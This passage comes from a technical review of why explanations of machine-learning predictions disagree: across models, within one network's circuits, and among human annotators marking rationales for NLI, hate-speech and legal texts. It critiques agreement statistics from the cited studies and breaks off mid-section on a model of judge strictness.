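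Agreement on the most important features looks much better, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for many raters) of 0.6 to 0.9. But the version that Spieker and colleagues cite sets chance agreement as if a guessing model would call each feature important half the time. If models instead pick $k$ of $n$ features at random, this version gives

$$\kappa = \left(1 - \frac{2k}{n}\right)^2$$

When models each pick one of 42 features at random as important, their kappa is about 0.91, because they agree that nearly all the features are unimportant. Kappa falls to about 0 when they each pick 20 at random. A high kappa for short lists is therefore weak evidence that the models share their main reasons.

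Spieker and colleagues suggest two causes for the disagreement. The data may contain several equally good clues. For example, a person on the crossing and a ball rolling into the street are both reasons to stop. Or the networks may be so large that they have many redundant ways to compute the same answer. They conclude that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem, but the large gap between the two types of model suggests that the choice of model also matters. They could not tell from their data whether the alternative reasons were valid, because the human labels cover relevant objects rather than relevant features.

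Scarce data is a third possible cause. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) selected the three best-performing models on each of five tabular datasets and trained them on samples of increasing size. The models' SHAP explanations agreed more as the samples grew, and varied widely with fewer than 128 examples. Some of the disagreement between good models may therefore disappear with more data.

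### Different models or unreliable explanations

In all of these comparisons, two attributions may differ because the models use different evidence, or because the attribution method misdescribes one or both of them. Comparing the attributions with each other cannot show which reason applies, and nobody has a correct attribution to check them against.

Software testers use metamorphic testing when they do not know a program's correct output. They change the input and check whether this affects the output as it should. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 37° can still check that the program returns the same value for 143°. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), three of the researchers from the driving study, applied this idea to explanations in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether each model responded as its attributions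 implied.

They trained 85 models of six kinds to predict California house prices and another 85 to predict wine quality. They kept every model whose squared error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine. They then used SHAP and LIME to explain each model's predictions on 50 test cases. The table shows how often five expected relations failed.

| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
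|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-rated feature affects the prediction more than the lowest-rated one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each model is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Features rated as irrelevant have little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
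| The effects of the top two features are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The third relation bears directly on the Rashomon effect. If one model's explanation highlights income and another's highlights location, the first model should react more strongly to income than the second does, and the second more strongly to location. The models usually did not react this way. The relation requires both comparisons to hold, so it would fail about 75% of the time if each were a coin toss. The observed failure rates are close to that, and Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations are often artefacts of the explanation method.

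That conclusion depends on how the researchers measured sensitivity. They shifted each feature by a fixed amount, whereas SHAP measures how a feature's actual value moves the prediction away from the average. A house in an unusually expensive area can get a high SHAP score for location even if a small shift in location would not change its predicted price. The researchers say a violation does not necessarily mean the explanation method has failed.

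An explanation method can also hide differences between models. On the wine data, SHAP gave two models different top features in 12% of comparisons, but LIME did so in fewer than 1%, even though the models came from two different families. The models may have shared a dominant feature, or LIME may have made them look more alike than they were. The overlap between two models' attributions therefore can't prove whether they rely on the same evidence. For this reason, the study of training randomness makes no causal claim about what happens inside its networks.

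### Looking for the mechanism inside one network

Researchers also search networks for circuits, small sets of connections that perform a task while the rest of the network is switched off or replaced with uninformative values. They often refer to "the" circuit for a task, as if there were only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on GPT-2, an early language model. In the paper's main task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with the right name.

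They gave each connection a switch and trained the switches with three aims: few connections should stay on, those connections should be able to do the task alone, and the ones switched off should not. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Both circuits solved every test example. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4% of the total, and shared only 96, an IoU of 4.1%. Two random selections of the same sizes would share even fewer, about 46. On eight other benchmarks, they again found two circuits with accuracies above 90%, and the IoU was at most 11%.

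The circuits had fewer connections in common as the researchers found more of them. Over 20 searches on the naming task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit and 11 appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, the figures were 6,560 and 20, so the penalty was not the main reason the circuits varied. Other circuit-finding methods also gave different results when the researchers changed details that should not matter, such as the names in the sentences.

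The 20 circuits had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone solved over 90% of the examples, and three of them alone solved 86.7%, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers prohibited these three, they could not find a good circuit for the whole task.

Chen and colleagues deny that this core is essential. Removing any one of the three connections from the full network barely affected its accuracy. They also found good circuits without all three by treating the task's two sentence patterns separately. But removing any two reduced the full network's accuracy to about 31%. This looks more like a small core with some redundancy than like 20 unrelated mechanisms.

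Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reach a similar view from a different experiment. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The circuits for common and rare words contained different connections, but the connections found with one kind of word also helped with other words. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow two distinct rules, and the tests found separate mechanisms in these networks.

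Overlap scores for highlights have the same limitation. IoU and F1 count every word equally, so two highlights can score badly against each other even when both contain the most important word.

The strongest evidence for mechanisms that really differ comes from networks small enough to check exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. When they interpreted the units as logic gates, they found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. Such interpretations can describe different algorithms. For example, one algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks whether only the first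 input is 1 or only the second is.

None of the networks in Méloux and colleagues' wider experiments had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. The median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two units to five, but the number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Because language models are much larger and also learn far more tasks, it is hard to say what these results imply for large language models. Méloux and colleagues do not insist that an explanation must be unique, since one of several may be good enough for predicting or controlling a model.

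### Several sufficient regions in one image

Human highlights mark parts of the input rather than parts of a network, so the closest comparison is an experiment that looks for several sufficient parts of one input. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind on photographs in *One Explanation is Not Enough*. They divided each of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set into a 7×7 grid of patches, blacked out all but a few patches, and ran the image classifier VGG on the result. They searched for minimal sufficient explanations, counting a set of patches as sufficient if VGG kept at least 90% of its original confidence.

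There are far too many combinations of 49 patches to try them all, so the researchers used two shortcuts. The first was to try only combinations of the ten patches that an existing attribution method rated highest. The second was beam search, which builds up several candidates in parallel. It starts with a few highly rated single patches, tries adding 15 other promising patches to each, keeps the combinations with the highest confidence, and repeats this until they reach the threshold. They also varied the beam width, which is the number of candidates the search keeps.

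They found that about 80% of the images had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, which is about a fifth of the image. They then counted how many different sufficient regions each image had, first allowing no shared patches and then allowing two regions to share one patch.

| Search | Mean regions per image, none shared | Mean regions per image, one shared | Images with only one region, none shared | Images with only one region, one shared |
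|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of ten patches | 1.56 | 3.16 | 87% | 79% |
| Beam search, width 3 | 1.72 | 4.18 | 84% | 65% |
| Beam search, width 15 | 1.87 | 4.51 | 79% | 59% |

Shitole and colleagues summarise these results as about two explanations per image without overlap and about five with one shared patch. The percentages support a weaker claim, because in every row most images had only one region, even with a shared patch. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the means. In the first row, 87% of images had one separate region, 9% had two and 2% had three. A mean of 1.56 would require the remaining 2% to average more than 20 separate regions, which is impossible with only ten patches to choose from. Either one set of figures is wrong, or the percentages and means measure different things.

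The number of explanations an image has therefore depends heavily on how much overlap is allowed. Regions with no patches in common are clearly different evidence, while two that share a patch may both depend on the bird's head and differ only in which bits of the wing they add. But the searches may have missed some regions, since a wider beam found more. The results for another classifier, ResNet-50, were similar, with beam-search means of 1.66 to 1.73 without overlap and 3.27 to 3.41 with one shared patch.

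This method avoids some problems with attributions because it tests the classifier directly on each region. But a partly blacked-out photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and the edges of the black areas can affect the classifier. When the researchers blurred the hidden patches instead, smaller regions were enough. Their test is also weaker than Cooper and Amgoud's strict definition of sufficiency.

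Knowing about several regions helped people predict the classifier's behavior. Shitole and colleagues gave 60 students ten questions, each with two partly covered versions of an image, and asked which version the classifier would label more confidently. Students who saw a diagram of several sufficient regions, with the effect of removing each patch, averaged 8.6 correct answers. Students who saw ordinary heatmaps averaged 5.4 with one type and 5.3 with another, hardly better than guessing. Other students did worse when the researchers removed either the diagram's layout or its interactive highlighting, so both contributed to the result.

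The students did not have to judge whether the regions were good reasons for the label, and some clearly would not be. In one example, VGG labels a photograph of a seashore as a shopping cart because a fence looks like one. Its confidence is 52% when only the fence is visible and over 83% when the fence's reflection is visible too. Together they correctly explain the classifier's label, but few people would accept them as a reason to call the picture a shopping cart. None of these experiments measured which of the models' reasons people would accept, and measuring that requires human judgements.

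## How far people agree on which words matter

One person's highlight can stand for everyone's if all readers of a text mark the same words. Otherwise, a model's score depends partly on whose highlight became the reference. The table gives published agreement figures for six of ERASER's seven datasets (Cohen's kappa) and for two hate-speech datasets (Krippendorff's alpha).

| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement on highlights |
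|---|---|---|
| FEVER | A researcher with the existing rationale | 0.85 |
| e-SNLI | Each of three annotators with their majority vote | 0.74 |
| MultiRC | A researcher with the existing rationale | 0.73 |
| Movie Reviews | Each of two annotators with their majority vote | 0.71 |
| CoS-E | A researcher with the existing rationale | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | Each of three annotators with their majority vote | 0.62 |
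| HateBRXplain | Two experts with each other | 0.62 |
| HateXplain | Two or three crowdworkers with one another | 0.49 |

DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement in ERASER as substantial or better. They give no figure for Evidence Inference because only one medical professional annotated each document, but they expected experts to agree. The FEVER figure comes from just 24 documents. Agreement is also easier on FEVER and MultiRC because their rationales are whole sentences, so two people who pick the same sentence agree on every word in it. Agreement also varies widely between texts. On CoS-E, the standard deviation is 0.31, half the average.

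People agree less about hate speech. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected about 20,000 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab, and three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of them chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted words that could justify the label, about 5.5 words per post. Mathew and colleagues report a single alpha of 0.46 without specifying whether it covers labels or highlights. Muscato and colleagues give 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for highlights. The higher figure for highlights doesn't show that people agree more about reasons than about labels, because annotators highlighted only posts that most of them had already labelled hateful or offensive.

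HateBRXplain contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Its two experts agreed more on whether a comment was offensive (0.75) than on which words made it offensive (0.62). Muscato and colleagues also report an average IoU between annotators of 0.35, evidently for HateXplain, and 0.67 for HateBRXplain, though the paper labels both figures "HateBRXplain". These values correspond to an F1 of at most 0.52 and 0.80.

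Even people who agree completely on the label can mark different words. In an experiment in *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), participants were nearly unanimous about the labels, with an alpha close to 1, but their highlights had an alpha of only about 0.3, even among people who had the same instructions and interface. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) gives an extreme example in which every annotator agreed that one sentence implied another, but the alpha for their highlights was 0.08.

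### When the majority vote includes the annotator

The ERASER figures for e-SNLI, BoolQ and Movie Reviews overestimate how well two people agree, because DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own marks.

Suppose three people mark words at random, each with probability one half. Any two of them agree on 50% of the words, which is a kappa of 0. But an annotator disagrees with the majority only when both of the others choose the opposite, which happens a quarter of the time. Each annotator therefore agrees with the majority on 75% of the words. The majority also marks half the words, so chance agreement is still 50%, and

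$$\kappa = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.5$$

The annotators appear to agree moderately well, although their marks are unrelated. This apparent agreement is weaker when they mark fewer words, but it doesn't disappear. Kappa with the majority is 0.43 if they mark a random quarter of the words, which is about the share in e-SNLI, and 0.26 if they mark a random tenth.

Real annotators don't mark at random, but a similar correction applies to them. With three annotators, either all three agree about a word or two outvote one. When they split, only one of the three pairs agrees, while two of the three individuals are on the majority's side. Disagreement with the majority is therefore always half the disagreement between pairs:

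$$A_{\text{majority}} = \frac{1 + A_{\text{pair}}}{2}$$

Here $A$ is the share of words on which the two sides agree. Correcting for this effect reduces kappa to roughly 0.5 for e-SNLI and to between 0.2 and 0.3 for BoolQ. These estimates are rough because they treat an average over many texts as if it came from one text.

Movie Reviews had two annotators, so a majority presumably required both of them to mark a word. In that case both annotators would have marked every word in the reference, so recall would be 1 by definition. DeYoung and colleagues report an average recall of 0.989 with a standard deviation of 0.102. Perfect recall on 95 of the 96 reviews and zero on the other would produce these values, perhaps because the annotators had no words in common there. The reported F1 of 0.80 is higher because of this guaranteed recall. If we scored the two annotators against each other, their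 average F1 could not exceed the reported precision, 0.69.

An example from Muscato and colleagues shows the same effect on a single post attacking supporters of immigration. One annotator marked six words, another marked eight and the third marked five. The words that at least two of them marked are exactly the first annotator's six, so that person gets a perfect score against the majority. The average F1 is 0.87 against the majority but 0.75 between pairs of annotators.

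The figures for FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E don't have this problem, because the researcher's own marks were not part of the reference.

### How instructions change the reference

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the words people highlight depend on the instructions they are given. They chose 100 questions from CoS-E and 100 sentences from SST-2, a collection of short excerpts from film reviews, and kept only items whose labels were correct and unambiguous. They told crowdworkers the right answer and asked them to mark the important words. Three workers annotated each item under each of seven versions of the instructions.

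Four versions of the instructions were vague, asking workers to mark either "words" or "parts" of the text that either "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more added examples to a vague instruction, showing either a minimal set of words or complete phrases. The last version was precise and told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

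Chiang and Lee then used the highlights to score five explanation methods. The table shows two of them on SST-2. The plain gradient method measures how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the numbers representing each word. Integrated Gradients adds up these responses along a path from a blank input to the real one. Each score is the method's kappa with the best-matching of the three workers, averaged over the items.

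| Instruction | Words marked, SST-2 | Words marked, CoS-E | Gradient score, SST-2 | Integrated Gradients score, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Parts that support it, with minimal examples | 36% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
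| Parts that support it, with full-phrase examples | 45% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Words whose removal would lower confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 |

On SST-2, workers marked more than twice as many words under one instruction as under another. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.34 and 0.47 depending on the instruction, which moved it from clearly behind the plain gradient method to ahead of it. The model and the explanations stayed the same, so a researcher could have made either method look more plausible by choosing the instruction. However, a lead of 0.05 on 100 sentences may not be reliable, and the larger differences between methods remained. For example, both methods in the table beat LIME under every instruction.

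The precise instruction also produced the highest agreement among workers on SST-2. Surprisingly, the examples did not increase agreement, although the full-phrase examples led workers to mark more. Workers given different instructions mostly agreed poorly with one another.

Most of these patterns did not recur on CoS-E. Agreement was high there, and a vague instruction produced the longest highlights. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions are shorter and people share common sense more than opinions about films. The comparison of explanation methods also came out differently, possibly because the model answered the CoS-E questions poorly. But the removal instruction produced the shortest highlights on both datasets.

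Sullivan and colleagues found that instructions and interface had little effect on how well people agreed, but a large effect on which words they marked. Participants who could drag the cursor across the text tended to select whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues suspect that dragging added noise to their own data, and cite evidence that people agree more when they have to click each word separately. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the interface affects agreement, but a reference still depends on the software used to create it.

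### Two lawyers reading the same cases

Experts can disagree too. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in international human rights law to read 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each applicant had alleged that a state violated one or more articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gave 76 case-article pairs. For each pair, the experts predicted whether there had been a violation and highlighted the facts that supported their prediction. They had already refined the guidelines on ten other cases.

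The mean kappa was 0.24, and individual pairs ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Only 13 of the 76 pairs exceeded 0.4. Cases averaged 2,764 words, of which one expert in each pair marked 485 on average and the other 373. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 means that the two experts marked roughly 150 of the same words, compared with about 65 if they had marked words at random. If the shorter highlight always lay inside the longer one, kappa would be about 0.85. The experts therefore disagreed about which facts mattered, not just about how many to mark.

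Xu and colleagues sort the possible sources of disagreement into two groups.

- **The data.** The law may support several arguments for the same outcome, the statement of facts may be unclear or repetitive, or annotators may lack information about what the applicant alleged.
- **The annotator.** People may mark carelessly or struggle with the software. They may have different opinions and training, or their views and the law itself may change over time.

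They then tested whether certain features of a case were associated with lower agreement. Missing information about the allegations had the largest effect. The Court's database often leaves out an applicant's secondary allegations, which the researchers had to recover from the judgments. Mean kappa was 0.09 for these allegations and 0.28 for the rest. Kappa was also lower for Article 6, the right to a fair trial (0.15 against 0.26). That article has many parts, and the experts did not know which one the applicant had relied on. Agreement was also lower when the statement of facts was longer.

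Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to underspecified information about the legal context. This did lower agreement in their results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because mean kappa was only 0.28 even for the allegations that the database did list.

Contrary to expectation, the experts agreed more on cases whose legal ambiguity had divided the judges (0.34 against 0.22), perhaps because later rulings had settled the law by the time the experts read them. Xu and colleagues also report, with surprise, that the experts agreed more when they predicted different outcomes. However, the paper describes the coding as 1 for the same prediction and 0 for different ones. If that is right, the experts agreed more when they predicted the same outcome, as one would expect.

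The language models in the study had mean kappas of 0.09 to 0.12 with the experts. These scores are low even compared with 0.24, but they look far worse if we assume that a good model should reach 1.

### Why two highlights differ

People can disagree about which words matter because they are careless, the instructions are unclear, they have different thresholds for including a word, or they have different reasons for the same answer. Only the last of these shows that an answer has several good explanations.

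Crowdworkers are often careless. Chiang and Lee warned workers that they would reject any answer with no words marked. Among workers with a past approval rate above 80%, about 17% of CoS-E answers were blank anyway, compared with 1.7% among those above 95%. Other workers marked only the first word, or mostly punctuation and words like "the". Even some workers with the platform's top qualification consistently did poor work, so Chiang and Lee picked workers by hand for their main experiment.

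Researchers can detect carelessness by having the same person annotate a text twice. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) gave annotators three texts again after several weeks to measure how well they agreed with their earlier marks. Someone with an unusual but settled reason should mark the same words again, while careless marks are less likely to recur. Three texts are too few for a precise estimate, but the method would work with more.

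Clearer instructions can remove misunderstandings. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in several languages, annotators initially reached 61–80% agreement, which rose after they attended more guidance sessions and annotated the texts again. But guidance can also teach people to prefer one good reason over another, so higher agreement doesn't prove that there was only one good reason.

People with the same reason may still mark different amounts of text. In the film review from earlier, one person might mark "extraordinarily horrendous" and another the whole clause "this film is extraordinarily horrendous". Their F1 is only 0.57, although both mark the same insult. One sign of a shared reason is a shorter highlight that lies entirely inside a longer one, as in the post about immigration, where the third annotator's five words are all among the first annotator's six. Kamp, Beinborn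 and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, built two versions of HateXplain's highlights, one with every word that anyone marked and one with only the words that everyone marked. The stricter version can remove extra words around a shared reason, but it also deletes any reason that only some annotators gave.

Different reasons are harder to identify, because somebody has to judge whether the alternatives are valid. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this for 47 English Reddit comments. Their annotators answered structured questions about what each comment implied, then reviewed their disagreements. One question was whether the comment was about a situation, a quality or a behaviour. The results for that question were as follows.

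| Outcome | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| All annotators gave the same answer | 38% |
| Somebody had made an error | 11% |
| The different answers were all correct | 23% |
| The answers reflected different but defensible readings | 15% |
| Some disagreement remained that fitted none of these | 13% |

In one comment about an earthquake in Turkey, an annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks while another recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan. The comment implies both, and each annotator chose a different one as the main implication. On this question, disagreements came from valid alternatives more often than from errors. However, the annotators were judging their own disagreements, which may have made them generous, and the results may not carry over to highlights.

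People can also mark similar words for different reasons. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, one sentence describes a manipulator's metaphor and the other says the manipulator created a simile. Annotators' highlights agreed fairly well (alpha of 0.43), but their labels split almost evenly three ways. One annotator argued that every metaphor is a simile, and another that the two are different. Written explanations can show this difference in reasoning, but highlights can't.

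### Where one highlight may be enough

Using a single reference is easiest to justify when people independently pick the same evidence. They often do when checking a claim against a source, because only a few sentences may address the claim. On FEVER, the researcher's highlights had an F1 of 0.87 with the existing ones. One of ERASER's models scored 0.81, close to the human level, and another scored 0.52. Since people rarely differ that much from the reference, the lower score probably reflects bad rationales. On HateXplain, though, a model with an F1 of 0.52 would match one annotator's highlights about as well as another annotator does.

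Cost is another argument for collecting only one highlight per document. BoolQ's annotators needed 21 minutes per document on average, and a single document in Evidence Inference took a medical professional 31 minutes and cost about $13. If a second highlight would nearly always match the first, the money is better spent on annotating more documents. Researchers can check how often highlights match by having two people annotate a sample.

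The two people have to work independently, though. *Learning to Explain: Supervised Token Attribution from Transformer Attention Patterns* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA, a set of sentences judged for grammar. It attributes the high agreement on SST-2 to clear sentiment words such as "excellent". But its annotators were checking highlights that a language model had produced, and two people can approve the same highlight even if they would have marked different words themselves.

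Telling annotators the label may also make them agree more. Most rationale datasets were built this way, according to *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023), which studied rationales from different demographic groups and let annotators choose their own labels.

High agreement shows that people tend to give the same reason, but not that they would reject other reasons. A single highlight can therefore test whether a model gives the usual reason. To find out whether an unusual reason is acceptable, researchers have to show it to people and ask.

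## Same answer, different reasons

Most research on how people's written explanations differ uses natural language inference (NLI), the task in e-SNLI. The task is to label a pair of sentences as entailment if the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradiction if the first contradicts the second, and neutral otherwise.

In one premise, for example, a speaker is sick of winter because everything looks dead. The hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. This assumes that both sentences are about the same season, so they cannot both be true. Another annotator also chose contradiction, but took the sentences to be about two seasons and guessed that someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer, when everything is alive. A third chose neutral, because a person who is sick of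 winter can still complain about the summer heat.

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) uses the term "within-label variation" for cases where annotators choose the same label for different reasons. For its dataset, LiveNLI, 48 native English speakers labelled 122 items and explained every label they chose, giving 1,415 explanations, at least ten per item. In e-SNLI, by contrast, people explained labels that others had already chosen, so their explanations may not be the reasons anyone chose those labels.

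Jiang and colleagues found very different explanations for the same label in 16 of the 122 items, or about 13%. They counted two explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. The figure may not hold for NLI in general, because they mostly chose items that had divided earlier annotators. All five original annotators had agreed on only 12 of the 122.

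People can also differ because they take a sentence to be about different things. In another item, the premise says that most pundits side with the commentator George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis says that he has a very large following among pundits because of this view. One annotator considered the size of the following and chose neutral because "most pundits" might mean two out of three. Another considered the reason for it and chose neutral because the pundits might follow him for something else. Annotators answered different questions like this in 28 of the 122 items, though this often led them to different labels too.

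### Eight kinds of explanation

It takes judgement to decide whether two explanations are different enough to count separately. *LITEX* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines eight kinds of explanation to make such comparisons more systematic. Six rely on the text and two on knowledge of the world.

| Kind | What the explanation relies on |
|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether the two sentences refer to the same person or thing |
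| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning |
| Semantic | Related word meanings, such as synonyms and opposites |
| Pragmatic | What a sentence suggests beyond its literal meaning |
| Absence of mention | Something in the hypothesis that the premise never mentions |
| Logical structure conflict | Logical limits, such as "only", "none" or two properties that exclude each other |
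| Factual knowledge | Everyday facts, such as that fire is hot |
| Inferential knowledge | Social norms, customs and likely causes |

A trained annotator sorted the three explanations for each of 1,002 e-SNLI items into categories. To test the categories, this annotator and a second one independently sorted another 201 explanations and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.862). The next table shows how many kinds of explanation each item had.

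| Label | Items | One kind | Two kinds | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 345 | 22% | 52% | 26% |
| Neutral | 327 | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Contradiction | 330 | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| All | 1,002 | 39% | 47% | 14% |

In total, 613 items (61%) had explanations of more than one kind. Explanations for neutral items varied least, perhaps because so many of these items can be explained in the same way, by saying that the premise does not mention something.

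The 61% is much higher than LiveNLI's 13%, even though LiveNLI had more annotators per item and more contentious sentences. The difference probably comes from the counting method. *LITEX* split explanations that contained several inferences, so one person's explanation could count as two kinds. This added 102 explanations. If we exclude one item for each of them, at least 511 items (51%) still have explanations of several kinds.

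The categories are also only a rough measure of whether two reasons differ. In one example, the premise describes a person working outside with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One explanation is that being "with" the pile implies being near it. Another is that if the person is with the pile, they are near it. These are practically the same reason, but the annotator classified the first as semantic knowledge and the second as inferential knowledge. A third explanation, that a person standing near the coconuts would be outside, makes a different point from the second but has the same category. The 61% therefore includes some rewordings and misses some real differences.

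In one e-SNLI item, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", for different reasons. One explained that people do not usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Their highlights would have a token F1 of 1 against each other. *LITEX* also gives an example of people who highlighted different words but wrote essentially the same explanation. When people explained that the premise did not mention something, they highlighted very few words in it.

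### How often people with the same label reason alike

In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the same team sorted the explanations in two more datasets, LiveNLI and a set of 500 items that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues collected for *VariErr NLI* (2024). A second annotator sorted 100 explanations from each and again agreed well with the first (kappas of 0.828 and 0.792). The team then took four annotators from each dataset and calculated how often any two gave the same kind of explanation for an item.

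| How the four annotators' labels split | Same kind of explanation, LiveNLI | Same kind of explanation, VariErr NLI |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 62% | 76% |
| Three and one | 56% | 60% |
| Two and two | 60% | 56% |
| Two, one and one | 54% | 50% |

Even when all four annotators chose the same label, two of their explanations differed in kind 38% of the time in LiveNLI and 24% in VariErr NLI. In LiveNLI, people who agreed on the label were hardly more likely to give the same kind of explanation than people who disagreed. But two people who gave the same kind of explanation were very likely to choose the same label.

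Hong and colleagues also found that individual annotators favor certain kinds of explanation. One person in LiveNLI relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in only 16%. The choice of annotator therefore affects written references as well as highlights.

### One person, a caption and a photograph

A person can also change their reasons without changing their answer. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) used 225 NLI items whose premises were photo captions. Five people judged each hypothesis twice, first against the caption and later against the photograph, and explained their label each time.

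In 170 of the items, the amount of disagreement changed between caption and photograph, or people disagreed just as much but over different labels. For these items, one researcher compared each person's two explanations, making 850 comparisons. A second researcher repeated 101 of them and reached the same verdict on 89% (kappa of 0.74).

| Label | Reason | Comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 414 | 49% |
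| Same | Same | 234 | 28% |
| Same | Changed | 157 | 18% |
| Changed | Same | 14 | 2% |

The other 31 explanation pairs were presumably too brief or vague to classify. When people kept their label, they changed their reason in 40% of the classified pairs. For example, one person chose contradiction both times, first because a girl was playing rather than learning a new program, and then because her parents were not in the photograph.

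The rarest pattern may occur when a person's understanding of the labels shifts. One person based two different labels on the same missing information. They chose neutral for a caption because the people in it could be in Colorado, then chose contradiction for the photograph because there was no evidence that they were.

Each comparison involves one person looking at two sources of evidence, so we can't use these figures to estimate how often different people have different reasons. But they are relevant to e-SNLI-VE, an older dataset in which most of the explanations attached to photographs come from people who had explained the captions. A model that examines the photograph may find a good reason that the person who wrote the reference couldn't have known.

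### Which reasons are good

Sorting explanations does not show which are good, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked their annotators to judge them. In the first round, four annotators labelled the 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, which gave 1,933 label–explanation pairs. In the second round, at least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for an item together, including their own, with no names attached. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which gave 7,732 judgements.

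At least two of the three other annotators accepted 82.8% of the explanations. The people who had written the explanations accepted 88.6%.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues use the writers' own judgements to separate legitimate variation from error. They count a label as an error only if none of the people who chose it still accept their own explanation for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (15%) were errors.

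In one item, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents each, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." The results for the annotators' explanations follow.

| Label | Explanation | Own author | Other annotators who accepted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The premise gives no maximum price (two people wrote versions of this) | Accepted | 3 of 3 | Legitimate |
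| Contradiction | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Rejected | 2 of 3 | Error |
| Entailment | "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" | Rejected | 0 of 3 | Error |

Contradiction counts as an error here only because the annotator who gave it changed their mind. Under a majority vote of the other annotators, it would have counted as legitimate. The two standards often differ in this way. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked all the labels by how often the other annotators had accepted their explanations. Of the 100 lowest-ranked labels, 47 were errors according to the annotators who gave them, compared with about 15 in a random selection.

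The rule also applies to labels rather than reasons. In another item, all four annotators chose contradiction, and one was later unsure about their explanation. The label was still legitimate because the other three stood by theirs. A researcher who wants a set of acceptable reasons would have to use the judgements of individual explanations.

After the researchers removed the labels that failed, annotators agreed more about the rest. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when annotators judged their own explanations, and to 0.69 when other annotators judged them. However, alpha would rise in the second case even if judges ignored the explanations and accepted only the labels they had chosen themselves, because this would remove the minority's labels.

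### Strict and lenient judges

Whether an explanation passes depends heavily on who judges it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a statistical model to these judgements. If $p$ is the probability that a judge accepts an explanation, their model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2.26 + \text{item} + \text{judge} + \text{writer} + \text{pairing}$$

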